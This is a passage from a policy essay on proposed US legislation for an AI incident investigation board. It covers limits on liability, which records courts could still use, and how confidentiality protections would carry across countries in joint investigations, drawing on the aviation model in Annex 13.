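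The two bills may differ on this point. Under Markey's bill, as Johnson quotes it, the board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability". That wording restrains the board, but by itself it would not stop a court from admitting the board's report as evidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, reviews under the ROOT CAUSE Act would similarly not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov goes further, writing that no one would face liability based on the board's findings. If a court read the law that broadly, a company might give its most damaging emails to the board first and then argue that nobody else could use them.

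A sensible rule would protect witnesses' statements to the board and its investigators' drafts, but leave logs, emails and other existing records open to courts. The attorneys general could then continue their cases with their own subpoenas. Some engineers would still say less than they know, because the records alone might expose them, but they would no longer risk having their statements to the board used against them.

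In a joint investigation, the protection would have to apply in every country that took part. An American law could stop an American court from using an engineer's statement, but it would not bind an Australian one. The Australian government's review has proposed making it an offence to fail to prevent a model from doing harm. Annex 13 deals with this problem by asking each country to restrict the use of the same kinds of records. Unless an AI agreement did the same, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to advise its staff not to talk to Australian investigators.
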